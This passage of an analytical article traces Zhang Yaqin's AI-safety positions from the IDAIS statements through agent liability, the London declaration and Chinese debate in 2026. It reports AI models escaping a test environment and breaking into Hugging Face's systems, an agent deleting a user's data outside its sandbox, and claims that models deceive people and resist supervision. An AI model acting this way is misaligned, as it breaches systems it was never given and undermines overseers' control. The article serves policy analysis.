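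The Shanghai signatories repeated the demand for safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release. They wanted red lines that countries could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe with safeguards added later. This third proposal is the least developed, but if it worked, human control would depend less on catching every dangerous model in a test.

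The organisers' page tags Zhang as a signatory for Beijing and Venice, which is good evidence that he signed both. He most likely signed in Shanghai too, but the evidence is weaker. An unofficial copy of the dialogues' website lists him among the Shanghai signatories, but it also leaves him off the Venice list. The organisers' page does not tag him for Shanghai, but its tags are probably out of date, because Hinton, a prominent participant, is not tagged either. The organisers' account of the Shanghai meeting does not quote Zhang.

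Two open letters followed that autumn. In September the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at the United Nations. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines. The Statement on Superintelligence, from October, goes further, calling for a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence. As quoted by Turning Point USA, an American conservative organisation, the ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It is unconfirmed whether Zhang signed either letter. Signing the October statement would be a considerable change from 2023, when he refused to endorse even a six-month pause.

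### Has AI crossed a red line?

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Yicai reporter 程 (2026), in *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够*, wrote that the incident made Zhang Hongjiang fear that AI had crossed some of the Beijing lines. The subheading above this passage states this as fact. Zhang Hongjiang had also signed the Beijing statement, but this was his judgement, not Zhang Yaqin's.

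He did not specify in the interview which lines he meant. The cyberattack line is the most obvious candidate, since the model broke into a real organisation's systems. Zhang Hongjiang said the incident's importance did not lie in how much harm it caused, so the losses may not have been serious. But the line limits ability, and a model that can break into one organisation may be able to do much worse elsewhere. The power-seeking line is another candidate, because the model gained access that nobody had given it. Zhang Hongjiang was most worried that the model's design had no malicious purpose. The lines could still apply, because the Beijing wording concerns actions and abilities and does not mention intent. Nothing in the interview suggests that the model copied itself, helped anyone with a weapon or misled its designers about its abilities.

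The incident probably crossed a red line as worded, but that is hard to prove. The Beijing signatories left enforcement to institutions that did not yet exist, and they set no thresholds for "serious" or "unduly". Their main remedy was more testing, but this model escaped during a test, so a laboratory that tests for dangerous abilities also needs an environment secure enough to contain the model.

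Zhang Hongjiang thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave physical traces that satellites and seismometers can detect, and only a limited number of institutions, mostly state ones, conduct them. AI models are software, and many competing companies build them. This is a serious problem for the verification proposed in Venice. Monitoring hardware would partly address it, because the largest training runs need big data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a file, but it would not help with a model that somebody has already copied.

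### Whether the meetings achieve anything

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, objected that at conference after conference, participants identify shared risks, sign declarations and then go back to competing. This happens, Dong argued, because defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. Americans emphasise existential risk from frontier models, which makes their own companies indispensable to any solution. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI, where they have regulatory experience. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance of the subject.

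That last phrase is also in the title of the Venice statement. Dong could take this as evidence that national positions enter scientific texts. It is also evidence that Bengio, Hinton and Russell could sign wording that suits China and combine it with audits and safety cases that would bind both Chinese and American developers. Dong's account explains why countries emphasise different dangers but, as Dong acknowledges, it does not show that the dangers are unreal.

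Gardels defends the meetings by comparing them with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He says they influenced agreements such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels is not neutral, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting. Still, the test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, so the lack of an AI treaty less than three years after Ditchley does not show that the dialogues have failed, though there may not be six years to reach an agreement on AI. The comparison also works best for agreements that each side could check, and Zhang Hongjiang expects this to be harder with AI.

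Dong does not want scientists to stop meeting. The 2025 essay recommends letting different systems of governance compete and learn from each other instead of waiting for one global agreement. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong gives scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere the more specific job of determining which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should provide before deployment, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing trade secrets. The Venice signatories had asked for much of this in 2024. A future dialogue could answer Dong's objection by publishing a test for one red line, with a numerical threshold, that Chinese and American laboratories had tried on their own models.

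## 2025 and 2026: AI agents, cyberattacks and biological misuse

Zhang's advice in 2024 was mostly about models and robots. By late 2025 he was also warning about AI agents. In April 2026 he signed a fifth IDAIS statement, on how AI helps people carry out cyberattacks and could help them make biological weapons.

### Zhang's warning about agents

Zhang is the sole author of *抓住人工智能大机遇* (2025) ("Seize the great opportunity of AI"), the foreword to issue 21 of that year's *Keji Daobao*, a journal of the China Association for Science and Technology. It is therefore better evidence of his own views than the joint statements. In the section on risk he made four claims:

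- The risk of malicious use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields had risen from "low" to "medium".
- Models were increasingly deceiving people, escaping constraints and resisting human supervision, especially when developers released new versions.
- The spread of agents would make AI's behaviour hard to predict and could set off chain reactions, with the potential harm growing "at a doubling rate".
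- The world's means of managing AI risk, including coordination between countries, were getting weaker.

He did not say who had assigned the ratings in the first claim or what would count as "high", so the change is hard to check. The claim about deception is better supported, because the scientists who met in Shanghai that July had concluded that some systems could already undermine their creators' control.

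The claim about agents follows fairly directly from figures elsewhere in the foreword. Zhang wrote that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples each year. A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 69 steps without a mistake only about half the time.

He also wrote that the unit cost of running a model falls by 90% each year. A company with a fixed budget could therefore run ten times as many agents of the same ability after a year, and even if developers halved the accident rate per agent, accidents would increase fivefold. The number of the most capable agents would not grow this way, because by Zhang's figures the computing power they need also grows tenfold a year.

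Chain reactions are more likely when many machines share a flaw. In March 2025 Zhang told Chen Zishuai of the *Global Times* that future robots would share 80% of their "brain". He presented this as an advantage because he thought robots needed a common brain to become generally intelligent. But a flaw in the shared part would affect all of them at once, whereas machines with separate designs would tend to fail at different times.

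### A responsible party for every agent

On 25 March 2026 Zhang spoke at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in Hainan, China. According to a news flash, *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026), he called 2026 the first year of agents and pointed to the explosive growth of consumer agents. The rule that every agent must have a clearly responsible party appears only in the headline, without his reasoning. It extends his earlier views that a machine should never bear legal responsibility and that every robot should have an owner who answers for it.

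Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, spoke at a computing conference that autumn and called for agents to have digital identities that others can recognise, verify and trace, to meet such a rule (Li Xinling, 2026, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*). A company might register an agent and receive a cryptographic key, which the agent would use to sign each request to a bank or shop. The bank would check the signature, confirm that the owner had authorised that kind of action and keep a record. If the agent emptied the wrong account, investigators could use the record to identify the owner. An agent that starts other agents would have to pass on its identity, or investigators could not trace those agents to the owner.

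This identifies someone to hold liable but does not settle who was at fault. At the same conference, Xu Ke, a Tsinghua professor, described a student who asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and deleted all the data. If users are liable, the student pays for something the agent did against instructions, and the developer has little reason to prevent it. Making developers liable gives users less reason to limit what an agent can access.

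A court could divide the loss, but it would need to know why the agent acted as it did. Chen Xiaoping, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, told a forum in July that combining opaque models with agents blurs responsibility, according to China News Service (2026). Wei Tao, who heads technology security at Ant Group, said that agents are very easy to mislead, including through the databases and tools they use. The person at fault may therefore be an attacker who planted false instructions.

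Copied and open-weight agents are a bigger problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model privately, alter it and remove any built-in identity. Banks and shops could refuse agents without a valid key, which would keep unregistered ones out of much ordinary commerce. But a hacker's agent gets in by exploiting a flaw or using a stolen key, and if the key is stolen, the record points to the victim of the theft. The rule would therefore work best for accidents involving law-abiding owners and worst for crime. This limit is more serious given Zhang's own forecast in *Keji Daobao* that about 80% of the AI industry would be open source.

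Liability also deters people only up to the amount they can pay. If an agent does $100 million of damage and its owner has $100,000, the owner bears a thousandth of the cost. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

Having a clear owner does not prevent harm either. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a responsible party from the start, since OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had done it. Preventing a repeat requires limits on the agent itself. A speaker at the autumn conference proposed four: an agent may plan but not rewrite its final goals, improve itself but not approve its own upgrades, use resources but not acquire more, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. These limits are similar to the Beijing red lines on self-improvement and power-seeking.

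### The London statement

The fifth IDAIS meeting, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, dealt with people who want to do harm. A register of owners is least effective against them. Zhang signed the resulting statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The signatories argued in the text, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, that AI lets more people do harm and lets each of them do more of it. They wrote that frontier systems could already do in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They therefore forecast that "non-state actors with minimal capacity", a term that covers both criminal groups and individuals, would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They considered some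 damage already likely because defenders had prepared too slowly, but wrote that urgent action could still keep it from reaching the scale of a whole society.

The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly and gave no date. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. By mid-2025 AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The timeline is probably slower because an attacker still has to make and handle a pathogen, while anyone can copy software.

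The Chinese wording was firmer than the English at Ditchley, but in London it was milder on cyberattacks. The English version says significant damage "is likely in the coming year", while the Chinese says only that it may happen. The English also puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. At least one version must contain translation errors, and neither includes a calculation.

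### What the London signatories proposed

The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for hacking ability and to write them into law. A model above a threshold would undergo tests before release, and its developer would delay wider access where necessary. During the delay, verified defenders would use the model to find and repair flaws. After the delay, developers would still restrict access to the models best at cyberattacks, for example by checking users' identities.

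How much a delay helps depends on how fast people can fix the flaws. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and maintainers can fix 100 a week. A four-week delay would leave 600 flaws open at release, while a ten-week delay would leave none. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall one after publishing it. The signatories also suggested filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of these models' training data, which they expected to slow its spread but not to be enough alone.

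They wanted the leading AI countries to be able to test frontier systems themselves, so that developers would not be the only ones evaluating them. China has some such capacity outside government. Guan Jiahao (2026) reported in *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* that Concordia AI released a new version of its risk-monitoring platform at WAIC in July 2026. The new version covers more than 80 models from 16 companies and five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control.

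The signatories also proposed mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. When screening an order, a supplier compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and can check who is buying. An attacker could order from a country with no such rule, so the signatories asked governments to coordinate. A harder problem is that this comparison may miss a new pathogen designed by an AI system, which is one of the dangers they described.

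The London proposals are also considerably weaker than the Beijing red lines. In Beijing, Zhang and his co-signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In London, they accepted that systems with advanced attack capabilities existed and tried to control who could use them.

### Testing the cyberattack forecast

Three months after the London meeting, two OpenAI models escaped their testers' control and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to China News Service, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a stronger, unreleased model. The incident supports the signatories' view of what frontier systems can do. It is much weaker evidence about who can use such abilities, because the models belonged to a leading AI company and one of them was not yet available to outsiders.

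Small groups' access depends heavily on open-weight models. Zhang Hongjiang told Yicai that these models are easier to fine-tune (retrain for a particular purpose) and more at risk of misuse than closed ones. If a developer released an open-weight model with similar hacking ability, criminals with little money could run it without the access controls that the signatories wanted.

The forecast runs until April 2027, and even then it may be difficult to prove wrong. The signatories predicted access to capabilities, not successful use of them, and did not specify which capabilities. A criminal group could have a state-level tool that nobody else knows about. The July incident fell well short of the clearest confirmation, which would be a small group without state support using AI to shut down one of the services the signatories gave as examples, including hospitals, water supplies and power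 grids.

### Zhang's optimism

Zhang gave these warnings alongside very confident predictions about the benefits of AI. In the March 2025 interview at the Boao Forum, he said that robots might outnumber people in ten years because they would become about as cheap and common as phones, and that people might then work only two or three days a week. With more than eight billion people alive, his forecast would require an average of over 800 million new robots a year, roughly two-thirds of annual smartphone sales.

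He was more cautious in June 2026. In *对话张亚勤：AI不是泡沫，但AI公司有泡沫* (2026), an interview with the Chinese business outlet Anyong Waves, he said general-purpose household and service robots might be more than ten years away. Developers lack data about the physical world, and more computing power alone does not give a machine good control of its joints and hands. He expected specialised machines, such as factory robots and driverless cars, much sooner. The two forecasts are compatible only if most of the eight billion robots are specialised.

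His remarks about risk in the 2025 interview are also hard to reconcile. He said people should take AI risk as seriously as nuclear weapons, starting immediately. But when the reporter asked about the greatest risk at present, he named "AI isolation", the division of the world's AI into separate national or political systems. He said people could overcome technical risks. One could defend this ranking on safety grounds, since rivals who work in isolation can't easily share tests or warnings, but Zhang argued instead that isolation would hold back everyone's development.

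In a talk show released in June 2026, Zhang discussed Hinton's comparison of developing AI to raising a tiger. He was confident that people could make AI a "lovable and obedient" tiger, according to 中金在线's *探寻人工智能 2026上线｜杨澜对话张亚勤* (2026). The article ties this confidence to dealing effectively with technical, human and systemic risks. It promotes a programme that China Mobile sponsored, so it may overstate his optimism.

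In his *Keji Daobao* foreword, Zhang wrote that AI was entering a stage in which its industrial use and its governance advance together, but also that governance was weakening while agents' abilities grew tenfold a year. Developing and governing AI at the same time would reconcile his warnings with his hopes if governance kept up, but he did not say what developers should do if it fell behind. His only recommendations on governance were more global cooperation and new mechanisms.

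The London statement gives a more definite answer by proposing that a model above a legal threshold be held back until tests and repairs are done. This is consistent with Zhang's objection to a general pause, because it delays particular models without stopping all research. His optimism and his warnings are compatible if he accepts that some profitable products must wait, and his signature on the statement is the best evidence that he does. Such delays could affect his own institute's work. By June 2026 the ten companies that had grown out of AIR were together valued at about 150 billion yuan, though Zhang told Anyong Waves that such figures meant little.

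### The Chinese debate in late 2026

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter asking for an international body to coordinate safety standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Caixin (2026) described the letter in its introduction to an interview with Gong Ke, a prominent Chinese scientist and educator. The interview's headline was that not developing AI is the greatest danger. Gong wanted safeguards, including ethical rules in the engineering itself and monitoring throughout a model's life, but he argued that society can't stop developing AI until it is absolutely safe.

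Gong's argument works well against a permanent halt, because a country without advanced AI would lack the tools that the London signatories wanted defenders to have. It is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks for a model that is unusually good at hacking, because such a delay requires neither absolute safety nor an end to development.

Other Chinese scientists put more weight on control. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, said at WAIC in July that people should never give AI agency faster than they can verify it (Jiemian News, 2026). That month, Zeng Yi said the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed and that people must not forget their responsibility to control AI (Guancha, 2026). Zhang Hongjiang acknowledged to Yicai that if one country stops, another will catch up, but he thought national interests should give way when human survival is at risk.

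The Chinese government has also addressed loss of control. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that officials warn in a safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". ChinaTechNews reports in *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) that officials were also writing agent rules that leave decisions with the user. Thorbecke wanted China and the United States to slow their race and let companies and researchers exchange safety information directly.

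Zhang shares Gong's enthusiasm for development, but the London statement is closer to Zhou's position because it makes release depend on testing. It is unconfirmed whether he signed the October letter, took a side on that autumn's calls to slow AI, or spoke about safety at WAIC in 2025 or 2026. Guan's report on the 2026 forum on agent safety quotes Bengio and several Chinese experts but not Zhang, which is only weak evidence that he did not take part.

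The most direct evidence that Zhang influenced Chinese policy concerns the spread of AI, not its safety. China Daily's *Asia turns a new leaf in its AI ascent* credits him with first proposing "AI+", or applying AI across the economy, at Boao a decade earlier. The government included AI+ in its annual work report in 2024, but this does not prove that officials took the idea from him. The evidence that his safety proposals influenced policy is weaker. The rules for agents partly resemble his demand at Boao, but Yu Rui made a similar case, and officials could have reached the same idea independently. Zhang was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Bengio. The role put him in contact with an international audience of policymakers but does not show that any government adopted his advice.
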